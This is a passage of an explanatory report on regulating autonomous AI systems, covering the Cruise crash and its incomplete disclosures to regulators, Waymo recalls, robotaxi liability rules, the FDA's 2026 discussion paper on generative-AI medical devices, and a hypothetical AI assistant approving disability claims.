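On 2 October 2023, at about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, as it might after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

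The next day, Cruise employees summarised the crash for NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but another report it filed ten days after the crash still left out the dragging.

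Cruise also met California's DMV and Highway Patrol on 3 October. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the DMV saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the complete video and received it on 13 October.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, gave a partly different account. It concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its meetings, but that connection problems had kept officials from seeing the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the firm found the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm also criticised employees for not telling officials about the dragging. IoT M2M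 Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* adds that the firm blamed this on a fixation with correcting news reports that the Cruise car, not the human driver, had caused the crash.

The review also had limits. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors.

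### Why the DMV suspended the permit

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation, because they might not respond properly after hitting a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but asking would not delay the suspension. To resume deployment, it had to show that it had corrected both deficiencies.

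The safety ground rested on a single event. Every car in the fleet ran similar software, so any of them might have dragged another person in the same way, though one event is weak evidence about a crash rate. Engineers could fix the software, and in November Cruise recalled it in 950 cars.

The misrepresentation ground was harder to remedy because it cast doubt on everything else Cruise had submitted. The DMV had granted the permit largely on the company's own tests, mileage and certifications. If officials could not rely on Cruise's description of a crash they already knew about, they had little reason to rely on its account of events nobody else had seen. Whether the employees had meant to deceive made little difference here, because an official who did not learn of the dragging would make the same mistaken judgment either way.

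Regulators had other safeguards besides Cruise's candour. NHTSA had the full video within a day of the crash, and the DMV learned from another agency what Cruise had not told it. Regulators depend less on a company's summary when they insist on the raw data and have staff to examine it quickly.

The 2026 rules make this somewhat easier. For test vehicles, the California DMV can now demand camera footage and sensor data after a collision, and can suspend a company that does not answer a request on time. Cars must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The most important part of the Cruise crash came after the woman was first hit, so that minimum would not have covered it. A regulator could also require cars to send crash recordings to an independent party, much as an outside firm held the images in the IDx-DR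 trial.

Cruise never regained its permit to carry passengers without a driver in California. Within days of losing it, the company stopped driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. In January 2024, Cruise offered the state's utilities commission a settlement (Cruise, 2024), which led to a penalty of $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Under the three-year agreement, prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the terms. The next month, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

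The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Losing the permit, and the trust that went with it, cost far more.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo has had several software recalls. The first, in February 2024, came after two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Cars running the same software may make the same unusual mistake whenever they meet the same situation, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do.

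In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district then counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and said five had happened after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. More cases followed in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, began its own inquiry.

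These violations came to light differently from the Cruise dragging incident because Austin's school buses have their own cameras. The district could count the passes without asking Waymo and could check whether the update had worked. Outside cameras record few of a driverless car's mistakes.

Also in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked hard and greatly reduced the speed of the impact. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. A car can react faster than a person once a child appears and still have been going too fast beforehand.

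On 17 November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The company then paused freeway driving nationwide; it had been using freeways in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

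Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities six months earlier because of construction sites. Either its changes did not solve the problem or the cars encountered a kind of site the changes did not cover.

The DMV did not have to establish a crash rate before acting, because California's rules define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue before an investigation can finish. The agency can also bar a service from one type of road and let it keep running elsewhere, but its 2023 order ended all of Cruise's commercial operations. Regulators are usually more willing to impose a limited restriction than a complete one, because it strands fewer passengers and is easier to reverse.

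To have a restriction on its test permit lifted, a company has to submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. If the DMV asked Waymo for similar data about freeways, a record without failures would be weak evidence unless it covered many construction zones. If the cars drove through 1,000 zones without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that drives through 1,000 zones a day would average three failures a day.

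### Traffic notices without a driver

Until July 2026, California police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who issues a notice of noncompliance during a traffic stop leaves it with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the incident as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline risks losing its driverless permit.

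The notice leads to a DMV review instead of an ordinary traffic fine. The department says it may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway. He thought how regulators used the information mattered more (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

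The number of notices depends on where police are and what they choose to record, so a low count may only mean that few officers were watching. Notices per mile can be roughly compared over time within one fleet, but not with human drivers, since police don't stop most people who break a traffic rule. Notices are probably most useful as individual reports. For example, a notice for one illegal U-turn can reveal a mapping error that would otherwise cause the same violation at that junction every day.

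The DMV also relies on the company to forward the notice from a traffic stop. Cruise's case shows the risk of this. Hiding a notice would be harder than leaving out a sentence, though, because the officer knows the notice exists.

### Who pays when the system is wrong

If a doctor misreads a photograph or a driver runs a red light, the law starts with that person's conduct. When an AI system decides autonomously, there is no such person, and companies and legislators have assigned liability in different ways.

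| Arrangement | Who is meant to pay | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Diagnostics | The company, which says it accepts liability for wrong results when clinics follow the label | Fault or a defective product, under state law |
| Doctronic | The company's malpractice insurer, if the company is liable | Fault or a defective product, under state law |
| Britain | The vehicle's insurer, which can then claim from whoever was at fault | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself |
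| European Union | The manufacturer | A defect, damage, and a link between them |

Digital Diagnostics takes this position because most family doctors cannot check a retinal result and would be reluctant to buy a product that left them responsible for its mistakes. The American Medical Association agrees. Its policy since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage the risk of misdiagnosis and must accept liability for it.

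This promise has limits. If an assistant forgets to ask about pregnancy and the software clears a patient who should never have taken the test, the company can argue that the clinic broke the terms. The promise also doesn't commit the company to paying for every missed case. The FDA authorized the software knowing that it missed about one case in eight. A patient in that group would have to persuade a court that the software was defective or that the company had been careless, even though the software had performed as labeled.

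Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who reviewed the Utah pilot, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company would have the same responsibility. She said courts had not settled the question, mostly because nobody had asked them to. The policy makes it more likely that a patient who wins a lawsuit will be paid, but it does not make winning easier. American courts often refuse to enforce disclaimers of liability in medical care, but none has ruled on the one in Doctronic's terms of service.

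Britain has the clearest rule for compensating victims. Under a 2018 law, if a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to compensate the people hurt, and no one has to prove first what was wrong with the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible to the government for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is not guilty of an offence such as speeding if the vehicle was driving itself at the time.

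The Act also makes it a crime for such a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. This offence covers the kind of conduct that ended Cruise's service. The authorisation system is not yet running, so nobody knows how readily prosecutors will bring charges.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. She still has to prove a defect, which can be difficult when the evidence is on the maker's servers. A court can order the maker to disclose that evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes the proof excessively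 difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

The directive holds manufacturers responsible for defects their updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This suits software that changes after approval, because a manufacturer could not defend itself simply by showing that the version the regulator examined was sound.

### Questions no court has answered

In the United States, whether a patient can sue a device's manufacturer may depend on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most state claims about a device's design, because the FDA has already examined it in detail. In 1996 the Court had allowed such claims over a device cleared through 510(k), which relies on comparison with an older device. The MiniMed 670G insulin pump had premarket approval, so a patient harmed by its dosing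 rules would find it hard to sue. IDx-DR was authorized through the De Novo route, and its later versions through 510(k). A patient whose disease it missed would have a better chance of bringing a claim, although the company could argue that the FDA's special controls for the device block it.

The doctor's liability is equally unsettled. A family doctor who accepts a negative result from an FDA-authorized test seems to be acting reasonably, but a patient might argue that her blurred vision should have prompted a referral whatever the software found. If the doctor wrongly overrides a positive result, that result will be strong evidence against him. Doctors will therefore probably follow positive results and think harder about negative ones, which would be safe but would increase needless referrals.

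Road cases have come closer to an answer. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had looked away from the road. But Autopilot is driver assistance, and the jury assigned most of the blame to the driver. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged settled with the company, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million, so no court had to decide what standard a driverless car should meet. A jury could compare the car with a careful human driver, who would surely have got out to look before moving. It could instead ask whether a safer design was available, and the lawyers would then have to examine the software.

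Companies have good reason to keep settling such cases, since one unfavorable ruling would apply to a whole fleet. In Europe, products sold before 9 December 2026 generally stay under the old directive, so the first judgments on autonomous software under the new one are probably years away.

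## Examining a general-purpose system: the FDA's 2026 discussion paper

IDx-DR receives photographs of an eye and returns one of two results, so its trial could test its entire task. No trial can do this for a general-purpose system, which accepts open-ended requests across many kinds of task. Even 20 yes-or-no facts that matter to a decision about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, and patients will describe their cases in their own words and may leave out some of the facts.

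Generative AI, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a system gives an unsafe answer to a question one time in 50, a tester who asks once will probably see a safe one. She would have to ask that one question about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the unsafe answer.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, addresses this problem. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks it is impractical to test every input such a device might receive. It is considering a method closer to how doctors are assessed, since they qualify without seeing every possible patient. The idea comes partly from academic proposals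 to license AI.

The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't change FDA policy. It leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only several years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions and accepted the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorized them.

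The FDA would assess a finished device for a stated intended use. Many such devices run on a foundation model, a large general model that another company has trained and many products share. A company that builds a prescribing assistant on one would have to test the assistant with its instructions and safety filters in place, even if the underlying model had already tested well. The FDA is not proposing to approve a general chatbot for all of medicine.

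### Placing a decision on two axes

The FDA would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The activity axis starts with functions that only inform the user, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Next are functions that direct the user to do something, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. Software that acts under a clinician's supervision rates higher, and software that acts fully autonomously rates highest. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe.

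Two of the FDA's examples show why it wants both axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than autonomously starting an order set for thrombolysis, which uses a drug to dissolve the clot causing a stroke. The two systems could be equally autonomous, but a mistake with the clot-dissolving drug can kill. In the 1995 American trial that established the treatment, 6.4% of treated patients had a symptomatic brain haemorrhage within 36 hours, compared with 0.6% of those on placebo.

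Strep throat usually clears up within about a week without antibiotics, although treatment prevents some rare complications. The main danger of a prescription is an allergic reaction. The task is also much easier because the infection is "confirmed", meaning that a throat swab has already identified it and the software only has to check that the antibiotic suits the patient. In this respect the task resembles a prescription renewal in Utah. If the software had to decide from a conversation whether a sore throat was bacterial, it would need much more evidence.

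The strep system can also safely pass a patient to a doctor when its result is uncertain, which delays her care by a few hours. The stroke system doesn't have that option, because brain tissue dies while the team waits, and the drug generally has to be given within four and a half hours of the first symptoms.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes refinements that would make it harder for companies to claim a lower risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer would not make it count as less directive. Reviewers would consider realistic conversations as a whole, since a chat that begins with general information may end with an instruction to change a dose. Functions for patients might be rated riskier than the same functions for doctors, because patients cannot check the output. The FDA would also count needless referrals as harm,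 so a device could not do well by sending everyone to the emergency department.

As Covington points out, the FDA has not yet said how much evidence each position on the grid would require, how the positions relate to the three existing device classes, or which generative functions count as devices at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business federation's response of 19 October, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber worries that a slight change in how a company describes a device could greatly change what the FDA demands, which would reward clever wording. It also wants the grid to guide testing and risk management without becoming a new classification system.

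### Ten elements of a benchmark

Before patients use the device, its maker would test it on many cases. The FDA calls this benchmarking. The proposal has ten elements, and each device would need those that fit its intended use and risk. The strep and stroke cases in this table are illustrations, not FDA test items.

| Element | Strep antibiotics | Stroke thrombolysis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Patient can't swallow her saliva, a sign of a possible abscess | Patient suddenly becomes drowsy, a sign of possible bleeding |
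| Staying within scope | Patient asks for antibiotics for her son as well | Hurried doctor asks the system to skip the brain scan |
| Knowing when it is uncertain | Patient had "some reaction" to penicillin as a child | Nobody knows when the symptoms began |
| Clinical knowledge | Chooses a safe drug for someone with a penicillin allergy | Recognises that recent surgery may rule out the drug |
| Gathering information | Asks about allergies, pregnancy and other medicines | Asks when someone last saw the patient well |
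| Calculation | Works out a child's dose from her weight | Notices a weight in pounds entered as kilograms |
| Communication | Explains when to seek urgent help | Makes clear to the team whether the order has gone through |
| Consistency | Same decision wherever in the chat the allergy comes up | Same decision when the test is repeated |
| Performance across groups | Different accents and levels of literacy | Patients whose records are in another language |
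| Acting through other software | Notices that the pharmacy has rejected the prescription | Waits for a person before an irreversible step |

The last element calls for human checkpoints before irreversible actions, which is hard to reconcile with full autonomy. Giving a patient a clot-dissolving drug is irreversible, so if the FDA applied this element strictly, the stroke system could prepare the order but a person would have to release the drug. The strep system could send a prescription by itself, since a pharmacist can still stop the order.

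A device could also do well on each element and still fail many patients. If it handled each of the ten elements correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all ten right in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). Few conversations will involve all ten, and errors may cluster in the same difficult cases, so the true figure would probably be higher. A regulator can't calculate that figure from ten separate scores, so somebody has to test complete cases.

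Another problem, which the FDA acknowledges, is that a foundation model may have been trained on the questions and answers in public test sets, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The agency is considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products on the same test, but these are useful only while developers don't know the questions.

Someone also has to mark thousands of free-text answers. The FDA wants markers who are independent of both the device's maker and the foundation model's developer, and it would apply the same condition to a large language model used as a marker. Innolitics favours using a model because experts could mark 1,000 reports by hand and a model trained on their judgments could mark the other 9,000. This would save the experts work, but if the device and the marking model have learned the same outdated allergy advice, the marking model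 will pass the device's mistake, so the experts would need to keep checking a random sample of the answers it passes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing the tasks in the device's intended use and stating where the device is unreliable. In the strep example, the two approaches would lead to much the same tests, but they differ on what passing means. The Chamber's wording is safer, because nobody has shown that a model that passes a sample of medical questions will handle the rest as a doctor with the same score would.

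### Good answers that users don't get

Even a model that can produce the right answer may fail to help the person asking. In a randomised study led from the University of Oxford and first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants had to say what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

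| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out details that the model needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition among several wrong ones and the user didn't pick it out. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people and poorly predicted how they would do. This matters for the FDA's proposal because the agency is considering "virtual patient avatars" for benchmarking, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026).

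The participants were healthy people acting out a written case, and someone with real chest pain might explain their symptoms better or worse. The models date from 2024, when general chatbots tended to answer without asking questions first. A current device designed to interview patients could do much better, so the experiment is worth repeating with the finished device. But the gap of about 60 percentage points in naming a condition makes it unwise to rely on a benchmark alone.

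In the strep example, a model given a clear summary that lists a penicillin allergy will almost certainly avoid penicillin. But a patient at home may not remember which medicine gave her a rash when she was six. Getting the right drug then depends on the software asking about past reactions and on her understanding the question.

### Five ways to test with patients or people like them

The FDA calls the next stage clinical confirmation and lists five methods, in rising order of rigour and risk to patients.

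| Method | Strep antibiotics | Stroke thrombolysis |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the software on past patients' records | Run it on past scans and notes |
| Shadow deployment | Run it silently beside a clinic's doctors | Run it silently beside the stroke team |
| Standardised patients | Actors describe a sore throat and an allergy | Staff treat an actor in a simulated emergency |
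| Clinician adjudication | Independent doctors judge its prescriptions | Independent neurologists judge its orders |
| Prospective study | Patients use it, perhaps in a randomised trial | The same, in an emergency department |

Giese, a partner at the consultancy Innolitics, argues that testing on old records and silent operation won't work for software that talks to patients, because its questions change what the patient says next. For example, if a doctor never asked about a childhood rash, replaying that visit won't show whether a strep system that interviews patients would have found out about it. By contrast, the stroke system works mostly from scans, laboratory results and the time of onset, so a hospital could run it silently for a year and compare its orders with the team's.

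Actors can solve much of the strep problem cheaply. If one patient in ten reports a penicillin allergy, a trial with 1,000 ordinary patients includes about 100 who do, and even if the system missed none of those allergies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. A researcher could instead hire actors to play patients with the allergy in 300 conversations. If the system missed none, that upper limit would fall to 1%. The FDA could then reasonably ask for a modest study with real patients, to see whether they describe their allergies as the actors did.

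The stroke system would need more extensive testing. If it raised the rate of brain haemorrhage from 6.4% to 8%, perhaps by treating some patients it should not have treated, a randomised trial would need about 4,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FDA has said that clinical confirmation might not always require a prospective study, but a fully autonomous stroke system would probably need one.

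The agency acknowledges that some of these designs may have samples too small for a traditional effectiveness endpoint, and it asks how large they should be. It also asks what to compare the device with when no single answer is correct. Options include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". A device that matched the median clinician would be an improvement for patients who can't get an appointment, but about half of clinicians would still do better.

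Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, regards the five methods as reasonable and familiar from other devices. But she argues that a company can't set a pass mark until it has specified what the device must do, and that the FDA doesn't explain how to write such a specification for software whose outputs vary.

### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

In one sentence, which contains the paper's most disputed idea, the FDA says it is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. Suppose the agency would normally want to rule out a serious error rate above 0.1% in strep prescriptions, which takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Under the trade, it might accept 300 such cases before release, enough to rule out a rate above 1%, and have the company collect the other 2,700 while patients use the product.

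The FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring. The company could repeat the benchmark at intervals, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and statistical checks could detect drift, a gradual change in performance. The agency also asks whether other software could do some of the supervising.

Innolitics makes the fullest case for the trade. The firm advises device makers and asked the FDA for this change in 2024, so it has a commercial interest. It argues that a study before approval measures one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, and that paying for the study before earning any revenue can bankrupt a small developer. Monitoring covers the current version and the patients who actually use it, and it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. It can also catch a change in the foundation model, which its developer may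 update without telling the device's maker, so Innolitics proposed rerunning a test set every night.

These are good arguments for monitoring but weaker ones for requiring less evidence beforehand, because the FDA could require both monitoring and a larger study. The case for accepting monitoring in place of some of the earlier evidence depends on the cost and delay of a larger study, and therefore on how many patients would go without a useful product while its maker ran one. That number will differ greatly between products, and neither the FDA nor Innolitics has estimated it.

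The trade exposes patients to harm. If the strep software's true rate of serious errors were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing the test of 300 cases. Reviewers who checked every prescription promptly would see the first error after about 100 cases on average. If they checked a 10% sample, they would see it after about 1,000 cases, when about ten patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. Most of them would probably recover after a rash or a change of antibiotic. Ten comparable errors with a clot-dissolving drug could cause several deaths. The trade may therefore be acceptable for strep antibiotics, but the FDA would have little justification for offering it to the maker of the stroke system.

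Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do under its existing powers. Lenz thinks the testing before approval fits existing processes, while the monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* expects the approach as a whole to require new statutes. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a similar disagreement that followed a November 2024 advisory committee meeting. The device makers' association AdvaMed told the FDA that its existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its pathways.

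The FDA's record is another reason for doubt. Its guidance has long allowed data collected after approval to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Its reluctance makes sense, because once clinics depend on a product, withdrawing it is harder than refusing it would have been, and a company that earns money from sales has less reason to look for the product's faults. Giese, who supports more monitoring, notes that the FDA has required it for a few recent devices but says it is unclear how the agency will enforce the requirement.

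Companies and hospitals also have not agreed on who should do the monitoring. In an earlier FDA consultation, hospitals and medical groups said that it should be the manufacturers' job and that many hospitals lacked the resources for it, according to MedTech Dive. Giving manufacturers the job is practical because they hold most of the data, but it also leaves the FDA dependent on companies to report their own failures, as regulators were with Cruise until they obtained the full video.

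RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments by the 19 October deadline, with widely differing recommendations. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, since the companies are best equipped to evaluate their products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants monitoring and other requirements to rise gradually with risk, and opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. That position is reasonable for a tool that helps a patient prepare for an appointment, but the Oxford study suggests that patients using a chatbot may need more protection than the Chamber proposes.

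Six days before the deadline, the American Medical Association published its own framework for AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework's central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". An AI system could therefore gain authority in stages, and lose it. The framework isn't binding, and it covers reviewing authority over time more fully than how much evidence is needed before granting it.

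The foundation model remains a weak point whichever side of the trade-off the FDA favours. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which a model's developer would confidentially describe the training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but it would not authorise the model for any use. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A device maker with enough bargaining power could secure more by contract, such as the right to keep using the version it tested.

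### A therapy agent that reached patients before authorization

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade in its TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies offer devices before authorization and collect data from their use for a later application. Giese lists Limbic, SonderMind, Cadence and Dexcom as participants. Limbic's product, Unpacked, appears to be the first generative AI device in the United States to do substantial clinical work with the FDA's knowledge.

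Unpacked is a voice agent that treats depression by telephone. Medicare patients get scheduled 20-minute sessions of structured therapy and can call at other times. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail people over 80. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient through safety alerts during sessions and later review, and they can take over. They don't approve each reply before the patient hears it.

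Limbic's software screens each message from the patient for risk, sends dangerous cases to a person and writes tightly limited instructions for the foundation model. More software checks the model's draft before the patient hears it.

The main study enrolled 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry. Each had a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's checks added. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing whether a human or an AI had conducted the session. On a standard scale of therapists' skill, sessions with Limbic's system averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists' sessions. The result held for four different foundation models, which suggests that the surrounding software accounts for much of the quality and that replacing the model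 might reduce it little.

The ratings measure how well a session followed good practice, and one session can't show whether a patient's depression improved. The volunteers also reported no risk of harming themselves, so the study says little about the emergencies that matter most. The test of Limbic's risk detector is hard to interpret too. On 2,626 messages it had an F1 score of 0.69, where

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

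and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous messages, with 56% of its alarms correct, scores 0.69. So does one that catches only 56%, with 90% of its alarms correct. The second detector would be far more dangerous, and the score can't distinguish between them.

Limbic has also analysed 19,674 conversations from ordinary use of its products in Britain and North America. A language model rated them, and clinicians independently scored 128 of them. Even if the clinicians had found no serious lapse in those 128, the true rate could have been 2.3%, or about 460 conversations. Nobody outside the FDA knows exactly which evidence persuaded it to admit Unpacked. The pilot could provide much better evidence if Limbic followed patients' symptoms over a full course of treatment and compared them with those of similar patients in ordinary care.

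### What the FDA has authorized

Companies have been more cautious with products they intend to sell outside a pilot. In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation, which offers a developer closer contact with the agency, to at least two generative systems for chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both draft a report that a radiologist then reviews, according to Mondaq. The designation doesn't authorize either company to sell its product.

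UpDoc obtained 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025 for a device that talks to patients through a voice agent. According to Innolitics, the device converses with patients but uses a deterministic protocol to make decisions, so the same inputs always lead to the same decision. The language model has a narrow role, and a clinician supervises. This design may have made it easier for UpDoc to show equivalence to an existing device.

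An insulin rule shows why this arrangement is much easier to test. Suppose a doctor's protocol adds two units if a patient's morning glucose has been above 130 milligrams per decilitre for three days in a row. If readings run from 40 to 400 in whole numbers, three mornings can produce about 47 million combinations, and a computer can check the rule against every one. The conversation still needs testing with real speakers because the software might transcribe "one fifteen" as "one fifty", but it can read the number back to the patient before the rule uses it.

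## Whether the precedents extend to general-purpose judgment

Unlike UpDoc's language model, which only handles the conversation, a general-purpose system would make the decision itself. The earlier approvals are good precedents for such a system only if the conditions that made them possible also hold for it.

### Five conditions, applied to a disability claim

The earlier approvals shared five conditions, although none met all of them fully. The decision was bounded, a reference standard supplied the right answer, someone could count the errors, a fallback existed for cases the system couldn't handle, and a person or company was liable for mistakes. Utah's pilots are the weakest example because they have only doctors' agreement instead of a reference standard.

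Suppose the US Social Security Administration let a general-purpose assistant approve claims for disability benefits. An adult generally qualifies if a medical condition prevents her from doing any substantial work and will probably last at least a year or end in death. The assistant would read a claimant's medical records and work history, then either approve the claim, starting monthly payments without an examiner's sign-off, or refer it to an examiner.

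| Condition | Eye screening with IDx-DR | Disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded decision | Four photographs, two possible results | Two possible results, but any illness, any job and files of any length |
| Reference standard | Expert readers with better photographs | Other examiners, who may disagree |
| Countable errors | 25 missed cases among 198 | Wrong approvals, which nobody appeals |
| Fallback | Referral to an eye specialist | An examiner decides, as now |
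| Liability | The maker says it accepts liability | The agency answers for the decision; the model's developer may not |

The decision has a limited set of possible answers, but the evidence can vary without limit. One claimant is a roofer with back pain, and the next is a bookkeeper with depression and failing kidneys. By contrast, even the aircraft system whose advice takes priority over a controller's only tells pilots how fast to climb or descend. The agency could limit the assistant to people with one confirmed diagnosis, such as the fatal nerve disease ALS. The assistant would then have a narrow job, and the agency could test it like any other narrow software.

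The reference standard is a harder problem because no scan shows whether someone can work. The agency could have three experienced examiners decide each test case independently, much as three readers graded each photograph in the IDx-DR trial. But if careful examiners disagree on one claim in ten, an error rate below 1% has no clear meaning for those claims.

Errors would also be hard to find, because the assistant would make only approvals alone, and nobody appeals an approval. US law already requires the agency to review at least half of state examiners' approvals before payments start. The same check on the assistant would find many of its errors, but would bring back prior review for at least half of the decisions it makes alone.

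The fallback to a human examiner carries over best because a claim can wait, although many claimants already wait for months. The agency can also correct a wrong approval at a later review, but repaying years of benefits may cause the claimant hardship.

Liability would need new arrangements. Wrongly approving a benefits claim costs public money but leaves no injured person to sue, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that an agency is using it to decide claims. In a survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians assigned more liability to organisations than to individuals when AI prescribed without escalating to a clinician, but accepted more of it themselves when the system communicated its uncertainty.

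### From 300 cases to 300,000

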